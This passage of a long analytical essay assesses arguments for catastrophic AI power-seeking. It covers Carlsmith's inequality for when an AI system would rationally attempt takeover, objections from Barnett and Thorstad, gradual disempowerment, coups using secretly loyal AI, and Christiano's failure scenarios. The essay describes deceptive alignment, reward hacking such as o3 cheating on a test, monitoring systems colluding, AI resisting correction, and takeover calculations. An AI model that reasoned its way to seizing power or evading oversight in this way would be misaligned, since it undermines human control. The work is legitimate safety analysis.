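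The weakest number in this calculation is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by asking us to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence equally well, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This claim is a judgment rather than a measurement, although it sounds modest.

The package also covers much more than AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points (one in 65,000). If the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade were only 0.1%, the spending would have to remove about 1.5% of that risk to break even.

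These calculations count deaths, but Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise doesn't require anyone to die. The total would not include people who lived on comfortably under the control of AI systems. Applying this method to disempowerment requires deciding how bad it would be for the people who live through it, or estimating how often it would involve mass death.

### Pascal's mugging

One objection is that this kind of reasoning lets tiny probabilities justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet anyway, and promises to bring back far more than it contains. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger promises more, until the reward multiplied by its probability is worth more than the wallet. Most people think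 Pascal should keep his wallet, which suggests something is wrong with multiplying very small probabilities by very large values.

The mugger wins because he can raise the reward without limit, but in the American example the most that people could lose is 340 million lives, or $3,400 trillion at $10 million each. To be worth $400 billion, a measure has to reduce the risk by at least about one in 8,500, so a risk of one in a trillion wouldn't justify it.

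The probabilities at issue aren't necessarily tiny either. Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, the last of which they describe as the most speculative, and conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, and nobody regards wearing a seat belt as a case of Pascal's mugging.

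The objection is stronger against arguments that count future generations. If the loss includes trillions of possible people, even a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh almost any sacrifice by people alive now. Shulman and Thornley say that this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilization, and most voters would reject that. They therefore prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis as a guide for governments.

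The reply to Pascal's mugging works only if the probability is large enough to matter on ordinary assumptions. Someone who defends that probability by pointing to the stakes can no longer use that reply.

### Whether the estimates are too fragile

Another objection is that nobody knows these numbers well enough to multiply them, as Carlsmith's range of about 0.1% to 40% suggests. The calculation for independent systems is just as sensitive to its inputs. If p is one in 100 million instead of one in a million, the chance that at least one of a million systems seeks power falls from 63% to 1%. We have no evidence that can distinguish between those two values of p.

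Shulman and Thornley reply that their conclusion doesn't require accurate estimates, because the risk often only needs to be above some low value. We don't need to know whether a bridge has a 1% or a 30% chance of collapsing to know that we should inspect it. Similarly, someone who was sure that the risk lay between 0.1% and 40% might support $10 billion of safety research at either figure.

This is a good reply, but the calculation depends on how much a measure reduces the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. If alignment research had no effect, or sped up the development of dangerous systems, a 40% risk would be no reason to fund it.

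For pandemics, Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by using the historical record instead of forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century. If another would also cost the United States $16 trillion, cutting its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI takeover. The closest substitute is evidence about smaller failures, and the step from those failures to disempowerment is the most disputed.

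### The costs of precaution

Precautions can also do harm. Thorstad notes that money and attention spent on speculative threats could go to poverty, global health or climate change instead. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new products and cures for diseases. Carlsmith mentions that several countries cut back on nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and he thinks this plausibly did more harm than good.

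These costs should be weighed against the benefits, and they can outweigh them. Suppose that advanced AI would save 100,000 American lives a year through better medicine, and that delaying it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The lower risk saves 340,000 lives on average. On these figures, a three-year delay would be worth it, but a four-year delay would lose more lives than it saved.

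The probability the argument needs therefore depends on what it is meant to justify. Suppose a moratorium on advanced AI would cost the United States $5 trillion. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion, the moratorium would have to reduce it by about 0.15 points to justify its cost. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should oppose the moratorium even if it would work perfectly, but could still support spending $10 billion on research. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support the moratorium if it would remove even a thirtieth of that risk.

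## The view that the answer depends on how easy takeover would be

Whether an AI system attempts a takeover also depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. A capable planner that expected to fail would have a reason to keep cooperating even if it wanted power, while one that was sure of winning might try for a very small gain. So the easier a takeover would be, the less an AI system would have to want power to attempt one.

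After writing his 2021 report, Carlsmith came to emphasize that the answer depends on how easy takeover would be. He published a first version of the idea in July 2024 and a fuller one, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, in February 2025. In the later piece, he says that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. Showing that an AI system has some reason to seek power isn't enough, because the system may have better reasons to do something else.

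### What a rational takeover attempt requires

Carlsmith lists three sets of prerequisites for a deliberate attempt at takeover.

- **Agency.** The system has to be able to plan, and planning has to drive what it does on this occasion. A language model might write a good business plan without choosing its words for their effect on the world. The system also has to stick to its plan, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. And takeover has to be among the options it considers.
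- **Motivation.** The system has to care at least a little about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. If it has to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes, it may not have time to steal computing power, however useful that would be.
- **Incentives.** Given everything the system cares about, its best plan for taking over has to look better to it than its best alternative.

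Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet, or nearly meet, the first two sets by default, because companies want systems that can run experiments or whole businesses. He is less sure about the time horizon. Few customers need a system that tries to make as much money as possible over all of time, although some will want a system to manage their retirement savings. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if a system trained to be harmless came to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

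He thinks the case for the third set is much less clear, even for superintelligent systems.

### The choice as an inequality

To illustrate the incentives, Carlsmith describes an employee who is thinking of hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have lied and stolen, and she will have to leave her normal life and live abroad under another name. If she fails, the police may catch her. Whether the theft makes sense to her depends on these odds and consequences, and on how happy she is with her current job.

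An AI system's choice has the same parts. Let s be its estimate of the chance that a takeover would succeed. Takeover is the better option when

s × V(success) + (1 − s) × V(failure) − C > V(cooperation).

Here V is the value of an outcome to the system, and cooperation is the best option that doesn't involve seizing power. C is the strength of the system's aversion to things it would do while seizing power, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls this aversion inhibition. He presents the comparison as a diagram rather than a formula, and he assumes only that AI systems will give more weight to likelier outcomes, not that they will calculate precisely.

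Suppose that a system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 90, and that its inhibitions subtract 5 points from either takeover outcome.

| | Takeover is easy | Takeover is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 70% |
| Expected value before inhibitions | 99 | 70 |
| Expected value after inhibitions | 94 | 65 |
| Value of cooperation | 90 | 90 |
| Better option | Takeover | Cooperation |

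The system has the same goals in both columns. Its desire for power isn't especially strong, since cooperation already gives it 90% of what it could get by ruling the world. It would still try to take over if its chance of success were above 95%.

A system with less to gain from takeover needs to be more certain of success before trying. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a more extreme version of his paperclip example, in which a system that has to make only one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has made it. Suppose the system is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, and ruling the world would make it 99.9999% sure. If there is a 1% chance that people would defeat it and destroy the paperclip, an attempt lowers its chance of ending up with a paperclip to about 99%. Takeover would make sense only if the risk of failure were below about one in 1,000. Carlsmith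 thinks the silliness of this example shows how little effort and risk Bostrom imagines takeover would involve.

### Why the classic arguments assume easy takeover

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature assumes something slightly stronger, that some AI system could take over very easily and in many different ways.

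This assumption removes most of the inequality. If success is nearly certain, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. And if there are many ways to take over, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. For example, a system trained never to lie might find a way to mislead people that doesn't count as lying by its own internal definition. The remaining question is whether the system would rather have taken over than not. To show that it would, Carlsmith says, the argument needs "only very weak forms" of instrumental convergence.

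High odds of success and a wide choice of methods usually go together, but they matter for different reasons. An aversion to killing might still stop a system whose only method was foolproof but required killing people.

A system that could easily take over might still not want to. In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain but would require a month away from home. This person might well stay home, even with no moral objection to anything the takeover involved. Seizing power can also destroy what made it worth having. Many people might accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not if they had to bomb it into a wasteland to get it. A defender can reply that the system would be powerful enough to take over without giving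 up anything it values, but this assumes still more about its capabilities.

The motivations that developers create also needn't be typical of all possible motivations. Carlsmith considers it an open question how well developers can select the ones they want.

An argument that assumes easy takeover needs only a weak claim about motives, but it needs a strong claim about capabilities. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. His best guess is that even a minimal superintelligence could get past the best security of early 2025. But by the time one existed, slightly weaker AI systems would already have spent time improving security and might be monitoring the superintelligence, and rival companies would have powerful systems too. It's also unclear how large an advantage a superintelligence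 would have over huge numbers of copies of a system only somewhat more intelligent than people.

If takeover is possible only by a few routes, such as hacking data centers and lying to people, even fairly crude training against hacking and lying might be enough to prevent it. If success is uncertain, we also need to know how much the system would gain, how bad failure would be for it and what else it could do.

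### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, replied to Carlsmith's 2024 essay that the alternative to takeover may be very good. An AI system could campaign for the right to own its labor, sell its services and use the income to buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful and risky by comparison, and many others would fight back, including AI systems with goals of their own. He expects that any future war for control of the world would be between mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems, not between humans and machines.

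Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thought this was really an objection to the assumption that takeover would be easy. If war would be destructive and might fail, takeover isn't easy. Barnett disagreed, because a takeover could be easy and still not be worth it. As humans become weaker relative to AI systems, defeating them gets easier, but there is also less to gain.

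Suppose AI systems lawfully own 99% of the world's resources. If seizing the last 1% would destroy 2% of everything, they would end up with less than they started with, even if they were certain to win. In the inequality, s would be 100%, but V(success) would still be less than V(cooperation). This is a gap in the claim that easy takeover requires only a weak motive. Even an easy takeover has to leave the system better off than it could be lawfully, after subtracting the losses the takeover causes.

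But the example depends on the AI systems already owning nearly everything and on the damage being permanent. One reader of an earlier outline of Barnett's argument pointed out that an AI system able to build structures around the Sun to capture its energy might accept a war that set it back 50 years, because it would recover from the damage and keep the extra resources permanently. The reader also noted that humans would remain an indirect threat as long as they could build new AI systems with different goals.

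Another reader raised a harder problem. AI systems might gain the ability to take over long before they had much legal property or any political rights. They might also expect their advantage to be temporary, because people could use AI to make rapid progress on alignment or replace them with newer models. That would give them a reason to act quickly, and it is difficult to negotiate a transfer of so much power in a few years. Barnett agreed that this was a problem, and said he found the other arguments for a sudden, violent takeover significantly weaker.

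Barnett's best evidence is that people with different values mostly live together without trying to conquer one another. He shares few values with most people, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. This shows that different values aren't enough to cause a war of conquest. The evidence is weaker for systems far more capable than people, since most humans have roughly equal abilities and would probably fail if they tried to take over. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett's reasons for peace would have applied equally well to modern humans and Neanderthals, yet the Neanderthals died out largely because of what modern humans did.

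A lawful alternative to takeover also has to exist. An AI system that can't own anything can't get rich by selling its labor, so its best cooperative option is whatever its developer allows. Barnett suggests giving AI systems legal rights, partly to remove a shared grievance that might unite them against humans. The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* develops this idea, arguing that the gains from trade between humans and AI systems would far exceed the gains from war. In AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview, co-author Peter Salib discusses the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Because sufficiently capable systems with property rights might soon own everything, the article also considers whether they would have a long-term interest in trading with people.

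### Takeover without violence

Kokotajlo also replied that people should worry about more than violent or unlawful takeovers. In what he called extreme examples, AI systems might invent an ideology so persuasive that people would willingly starve to feed a growing robot economy, or they might bribe politicians to legalize heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories across the ocean floor and boil the oceans.

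Barnett said he would count boiling the oceans as violent and unlawful. Kokotajlo answered that the systems could use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and that people don't usually call it violence when coal companies cause floods by warming the climate.

Barnett conceded that his argument doesn't cover cases in which people voluntarily hand over control. He thinks a peaceful takeover would be much better than a violent one and not very bad in itself, especially if the AI systems had rich experiences of their own. But a peaceful takeover could still turn out badly. Another commenter suggested that AI systems that had come to power lawfully might decide that humans used too many resources, and then lawfully reduce humans' rights and numbers until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve.

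The disagreement is partly about what counts as a catastrophe. Carlsmith's Disempowerment premise requires misaligned power-seeking but not violence, so it could cover some peaceful transfers of control but not all. Someone who accepts Barnett's case against war could still expect AI systems to seek power by persuasion and lobbying, which take fewer resources and carry less risk than war.

Barnett's objection also lowers the risk less than it may seem to. In his outline, he called the probability of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years low, at perhaps 10%. That is about twice Carlsmith's overall estimate from 2021 for a slightly different outcome by 2070.

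### What Carlsmith conceded

Another reader of the 2024 essay complained that critics had been making its central point for years, some in direct response to the 2021 report. The reader quoted a 2023 piece in which Thorstad had already distinguished between power being useful and an agent pursuing it. The reader also said the 2021 report didn't seem to discuss whether a misaligned system, weighing its own costs and benefits, might prefer to leave humanity in charge.

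Carlsmith replied that this wasn't quite right and quoted passages in which the report had considered the costs and benefits. These included passages on a contractor with no access to the company's bank account, the difference between starting a billion-dollar company and picking up a billion-dollar check, and the weaker incentives of systems that care only about the near future. The reader retracted the criticism and apologized.

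Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was "one of the weakest parts" of his 2021 report, and he added citations to several of the critics. Its hypothesis was that a misaligned planner would seek power on at least some possible inputs. To predict whether a system will seek power on the inputs it actually receives, we have to ask whether developers can control its objectives, abilities and circumstances well enough that seeking power isn't its best option. The report had discussed this as a separate engineering problem, and Carlsmith thought he should have explained more clearly how the two discussions fit together.

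In his reply, he still accepts something close to the classic argument for systems that could take over very easily by many routes. For weaker systems, he thinks there is no clean argument, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

We can't tell from the concession how his probabilities change. Readers who took the 2021 hypothesis as nearly the whole case for Alignment Difficulty should now be less confident in that premise, but those who relied on the report's discussion of the engineering problems have less reason to change their minds.

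### When no single system is dominant

Carlsmith thinks we may be able to keep any single AI system from ever having a decisive strategic advantage, but that this wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem. He defines a global vulnerability condition as one in which humanity stays in power only because people succeed in restricting what AI systems can do, because the systems choose not to seize power when they have a real chance of success, or both.

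A world with a single dominant system is an extreme case. In other cases, humanity depends on several systems to keep one another in check. An AI system that monitors another might be unable to take over alone, but it could approve actions it recognized as dangerous. The systems could also fail people without cooperating. If one company's model went rogue and people asked a second company's model to help stop it, the second might go rogue for its own reasons.

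These cases widen the concern because the usual way to restrain a powerful AI system relies on other AI systems. Carlsmith's optimism about avoiding a single dominant system depends on the work of these other systems, so measures that prevent one kind of vulnerability can create another. He thinks simpler tools could do some of that work, including programs without goals and systems whose only goal is the immediate task. Checking code for hidden weaknesses, for example, doesn't require long-term planning. Still, he expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to some form of global vulnerability.

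Even if humanity is vulnerable to a takeover, one may not be likely, and an argument that many systems will take over needs more assumptions than an argument that one will. All the systems needed for the takeover have to be misaligned. If they act together, they have to be able to coordinate and have a reason to. If ten systems with different goals divided the world equally, each would get a tenth of the resources it could have had alone, so V(success) would be lower for each. They might also do better by making a deal that left some humans with real power. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, but Carlsmith points out that even copies could be selfish, like clones of a ruthless egoist. If the systems act separately, they all have to go rogue before people have time to correct the first failures.

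If any group of AI systems could easily take over despite these obstacles, a weak motive would again be enough.

### How much a weaker system would have to want power

To see how the required motive changes with a system's chance of success, count failure as worth nothing to the system and ignore its inhibitions. Takeover is then the better option only when

V(success) ÷ V(cooperation) > 1 ÷ s.

| Chance of success | How many times as valuable as cooperation success must be |
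|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

If a takeover attempt has a 99% chance of success, a slight preference for being in charge is enough to motivate it, and a wide range of goals might produce one. If the chance is 1%, the system has to value control a hundred times as much as anything it could get by cooperating. Inhibitions against taking over mean it must value control even more. A system whose goals are easy to satisfy, or that gains less and less from each additional resource, would have no reason to accept such low odds, though one that always valued a second galaxy as much as the first might. Tarsney's mathematical analysis of near-absolute power supports the same view.

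A large ratio can come from having little to lose as well as from a large appetite. A system that expected its developer to delete it tomorrow might value cooperation at 1 and successful takeover at 100, and would attempt takeover at any chance of success above 1%. One reader of Carlsmith's 2024 essay expected misaligned systems to value cooperation at close to zero, because their goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. That is possible, but it assumes that training will go very badly, and the usefulness of power is no evidence that it will.

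This is one reason Carlsmith wants developers to reduce both an AI system's chance of taking over and its motivation to try. Societies prevent crime in similar ways, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. To reduce an AI system's motivation, developers could strengthen its inhibitions or give it more of what it wants when it cooperates. Carlsmith is wary of trying to make failure worse for AI systems, for both ethical and practical reasons.

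Weak systems may still seek smaller amounts of power. A system might find it much easier to copy itself to another computer than to take over the world, so a weaker motive could be enough. Carlsmith notes that a takeover might begin with systems that want only somewhat more freedom or resources, although he expects them to aim directly at takeover at some point. When they do, the inequality applies again, perhaps with better odds than they had at first.

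The weaker AI systems are, the stronger their motives for takeover must be for the argument to work. To defend Disempowerment, someone who thinks the most capable systems will have only a one in ten chance of taking over needs more than the claim that power is useful. They need evidence that training will produce systems that value control at least ten times as much as the best outcome they could get by cooperating, or a reason to think the systems' chances will improve.

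## The view that catastrophe could come without instrumental convergence

An AI system may gain power without wanting it because people keep handing it over. Writers have also described catastrophes in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses, institutions pursue targets that no longer match what people want, somebody uses AI to seize power, or training produces an AI system that values power for its own sake. None of these scenarios seems to depend on instrumental convergence, so Thorstad's objections might not apply to them.

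Instrumental convergence is easy to overlook when the agents aren't AI systems. Money and influence help companies whatever they sell, and politicians whatever they want to do in office. An argument for catastrophe in which no AI system seeks power may still depend on people and institutions seeking it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't run without people. A government that depends on taxing its workers has a reason to educate them, and one that relies on human soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse.

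AI could remove this dependence. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems can do most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. As wages disappear, people lose much of their influence as consumers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states that depend on oil revenue. If its police are automated, it also has less reason to fear its citizens.

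Culture could change in a similar way. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out because it loses the people who spread it. If AI systems could spread it instead, losing those people would no longer stop it.

A problem in one area also weakens the remedies in the others. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich but have little say over the economy. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

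Every AI system in this story could be doing what its owner asked. Competition alone could shift control. Suppose 10 of 100 equally large companies hand their decisions to AI systems and grow by 10% a year, while the other 90 keep people in charge and grow by 3%. The ten companies' share of the total rises from 10% to about 44% after 30 years and 75% after 50. None of the ten has to want power over the others. This is selection rather than instrumental convergence, which explains behavior by what an agent has reason to do.

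Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why people wouldn't stop the process. They argue that companies would spend their growing wealth on lobbying, and that states would compete with one another or put their own survival ahead of their citizens. This behavior reflects familiar convergent reasons for seeking money and security. So the argument for gradual disempowerment needs instrumental convergence in people and institutions, mainly to explain why the process is hard to reverse, but it doesn't need it in AI systems.

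### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this treat people as onlookers, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

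This is a good reason to doubt a smooth global decline, but the machine-breakers are a weak precedent, since Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. A country that holds back may also fall behind those that don't. In Jedlička's account, people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI could themselves cause some of the worst upheavals.

People might also notice that they are losing control too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control could go undetected until people have given up their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that each decision made without people leaves them with less of the expertise they would need to challenge the next one. Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither work shows how strong they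 would be.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). When human labor loses its value, the income will go to whoever owns the companies and the AI systems. The few dozen people who control the leading countries and AI companies will get plenty of warning if their AI advisers are truthful, and they are few enough to agree on limits. Davidson therefore expects most versions of gradual disempowerment either to concentrate power in a small elite or to depend on AI systems being misaligned. He guesses that an outcome where everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

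One reply is that owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. Kulveit and colleagues borrow an example from Millidge, in which the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were people too, and the owners of AI companies are much closer to the new source of wealth than the landowners were. The example shows that one elite can lose its place, but it doesn't show that everyone could.

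Davidson also tries to build the best version of the argument himself. He imagines about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People find these systems profitable, and come to think it's fine if an AI system spends some resources on its own projects. They prefer AI advisers that play down the danger. People who object tend to start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

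Davidson found this more convincing than he expected, although power-seeking AI still worries him a lot more. He doubts that AI systems would stay slightly misaligned for long. If they are good enough to help with alignment research, they may fix the problem, and if they secretly sabotage that research, the danger again comes from AI systems that seek power.

### Whether handing over control is a catastrophe

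We let pilots fly us and fund managers invest our pensions without feeling disempowered. Davidson argues that if AI systems are well aligned and more competent than people, refusing to let them make decisions could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, also doesn't treat deferring to an AI system as a problem in itself.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Someone who can dismiss an AI fund manager has only delegated their influence. But if dismissing it would bankrupt them, or if they could no longer tell whether it was doing a good job, the right to dismiss it would be worth very little.

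AI systems could take away people's influence without being hostile. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes three ways Bales thinks AI could disempower humans. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, which sounds like a takeover. They could also leave people less able to get what they want, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future, and neither of these sounds much like a takeover.

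Kulveit and colleagues would count losing control as an enormous loss of potential even if people still lived comfortably, because people could no longer direct resources toward their own ends. Someone who expects AI systems to use those resources well could disagree. Carlsmith gives his Catastrophe premise 95%, but that probability is conditional on AI systems having taken power in ways their designers didn't intend. It doesn't apply to a handover that people chose, so anyone who considers that outcome catastrophic needs a separate argument.

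### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" picture, which she links to instrumental convergence, a very advanced AI system causes a sudden disaster. In her "accumulative" picture, less severe harms build up and interact until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the erosion of trust.

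An invented example shows how this could matter even if no single harm is very large. Suppose that only a once-in-1,000-years shock could bring down a healthy society, but a once-in-50-years shock could bring down a weakened one. Weakening the society raises its chance of collapse in any given decade from 1% to about 18%. The final shock might be a war or natural disaster unrelated to AI.

None of this requires instrumental convergence. Companies and governments may cause some of the harms while seeking influence, but accidents and careless use could also gradually weaken a society.

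The weak point of this view is that societies repair damage and learn from it, so the harms have to arrive faster than people can deal with them. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to specify the critical thresholds. The collapse also has to be permanent to count as existential, and many collapses wouldn't be. Carlsmith points out that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive, whereas a power-seeking AI system would actively work to keep its power. Without such an opponent, it is harder to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

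### Institutions that optimize what they can measure

Christiano described a slower failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at reaching easily measured goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever works. Reported crime is much easier to measure than whether the police are preventing crime, and an investor's wealth on paper is easier to measure than the real control it brings.

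At first, people notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about, and they improve it. As society becomes more complicated, they need AI systems to do this too, and they have to judge those systems by another measure. For example, the police keep complaints down by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, since for a while they really are getting richer.

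As *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out, the scenario assumes that the gap between easily measured goals and other goals is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. Language models have since become good at following vague requests, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. But o3 cheated on METR's programming test, which shows that a system can understand what a person wants and still pursue the score.

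The scenario starts without any AI system seeking power, but AI systems may come to seek it. A police system that suppresses complaints is gaining control over information because this improves its score. Christiano also expects that millions of systems pursuing simple goals will eventually work against large attempts to fix the problem. Resisting correction is one of the behaviors that instrumental convergence predicts. The argument needs convergence only in people and institutions if the resistance comes from companies and officials with a stake in the old measures, but it needs convergence in AI if the AI systems themselves resist.

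The essay's second scenario explicitly relies on the thesis. It describes a version of deceptive alignment, in which AI systems perform well in training in order to gain influence. Christiano worries that such systems could be common, partly because so many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. They would behave well until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. But he says he doesn't know how often training would produce them, and it might instead give systems roughly the right goals before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

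Carl Shulman added in a comment on the essay that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so selection favors them, as it does with living things. This could happen even if few goals led to power-seeking, provided that a few systems sought power and nobody removed them. Shulman also complained that readers wrongly assumed that Christiano's scenarios involved no robot armies. He thinks that if people lose permanently, AI systems will end up controlling military force that people can't overcome.

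### People who use AI to harm others or seize power

Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible might use AI to design a biological weapon. This needs no instrumental convergence, because killing is the person's final goal and the AI system just follows instructions. But the attack would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed nearly everyone or prevented the survivors from recovering, and the people defending against it would have AI systems too.

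Seizing power with AI is a different kind of misuse. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a summary of a report by Davidson and colleagues, notes that even dictators need soldiers and officials willing to obey them. AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or a company's leader might secretly build loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group might also have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons.

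In the report's fictional example, Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has these systems make every later model secretly loyal to him, including those in military drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

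Reeves seems to want power mostly to prevent what he sees as a disaster, and somebody with the opposite politics would have had the same reason to take it. So this argument depends on instrumental convergence in people but not in AI. We have better evidence for it in people, since we know that some people will seize a country if they can. Most people wouldn't, but the argument requires only one person who would and is in a position to do it.

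A coup in one country isn't by itself a global catastrophe, but Davidson suggests that someone who had taken over the leading country in AI could go on to take over the world. The regime might also be unusually stable, because the ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI. The outcome could fit Ord's description of a civilization that survives in a permanently terrible form, though it wouldn't be disempowerment in Carlsmith's sense, which involves losing power to AI systems.

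Developers could test AI systems for secret loyalties, and governments could ensure that no small group has sole access to the best ones. Davidson argues that even powerful people should support such rules now, while they don't know who would end up in control. But he accepts that a leader intent on seizing power might be able to remove many of these safeguards.

### AI that wants power for its own sake

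Carlsmith mentions in a footnote that an AI system might value power for its own sake because having power was correlated with good performance in training. This is the more direct of the two routes to power-seeking that Ngo and colleagues describe.

This argument works only if resources help with many different training tasks, which is Thorstad's Goal Realization applied to the tasks developers set rather than to the system's own goals. For AI, the argument therefore still needs the instrumental convergence thesis, but only as a claim about what was useful in training. It would not need the thesis at all if a developer directly rewarded the system for gaining power, for instance by training it to accumulate as much money as possible.

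A desire for power acquired this way might be quite limited. An agent that learned to value extra memory while writing programs may have no interest in running a government. The argument needs evidence that the desire would extend well beyond the situations that produced it to support a prediction of takeover.

Wanting to score well in training is different from wanting power for its own sake. A system that wanted only high scores would seek power just as a means to them, which is ordinary instrumental convergence. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that training may favor AI systems that want to do well in training for its own sake over "schemers", which do well only to serve some long-term goal. A schemer needs an extra step of reasoning that training never uses, so that step might gradually disappear. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*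 says that cheating by current models increasingly looks like the result of wanting to score well.

### What Carlsmith's estimate leaves out

Carlsmith says at the start of his report that he is examining one specific worry and that there are "lots of other ways to be worried about AI". His original 5% estimate covers only futures in which all six of his premises are true, so it leaves out voluntary handovers, accumulated harms and human coups. His definition of misaligned power-seeking doesn't depend on why an AI system wants power, so a system that wants power for its own sake could make his premises true, but he doesn't base his case on that possibility.

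| Route to catastrophe | Where it needs instrumental convergence | Whether the 5% covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | People and institutions | No |
| Accumulating harms | Nowhere | No |
| Optimizing what is measurable | People and institutions, or AI if the systems resist correction | Only if AI systems seek power |
| Influence-seeking AI | AI | Yes |
| Mass killing with AI | Nowhere | No |
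| AI-assisted coups | People | No |
| AI that values power for itself | AI, to explain why training rewards power | Yes |

Someone could therefore reject the power-seeking argument and still worry a lot about AI. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. But even if Critch is right, that is no reason to raise Carlsmith's 40% for Alignment Difficulty, because a gradual handover could happen whether or not AI systems seek power.

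Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned power-seeking at 1% and from gradual disempowerment at 10%. Their total is about 11%, or a little less if the two overlap. If researchers then showed that training reliably prevents misaligned power-seeking, the 1% would disappear and most of the 10% would remain. Likewise, citing the risk of coups does not defend the power-seeking argument against Thorstad, because coups are a separate route to catastrophe.

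The routes to catastrophe can still affect one another. If people have already put AI systems in charge of the army and the economy, a takeover is more likely to succeed, so a weaker desire for power would be enough to motivate one, although the handover doesn't give the systems that desire.

The distinction also affects what to do. Carlsmith says he would feel substantially better if developers could reliably get AI systems to behave as intended. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because companies and governments could use perfectly obedient systems to make people unnecessary.

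## Whether the premises should be multiplied

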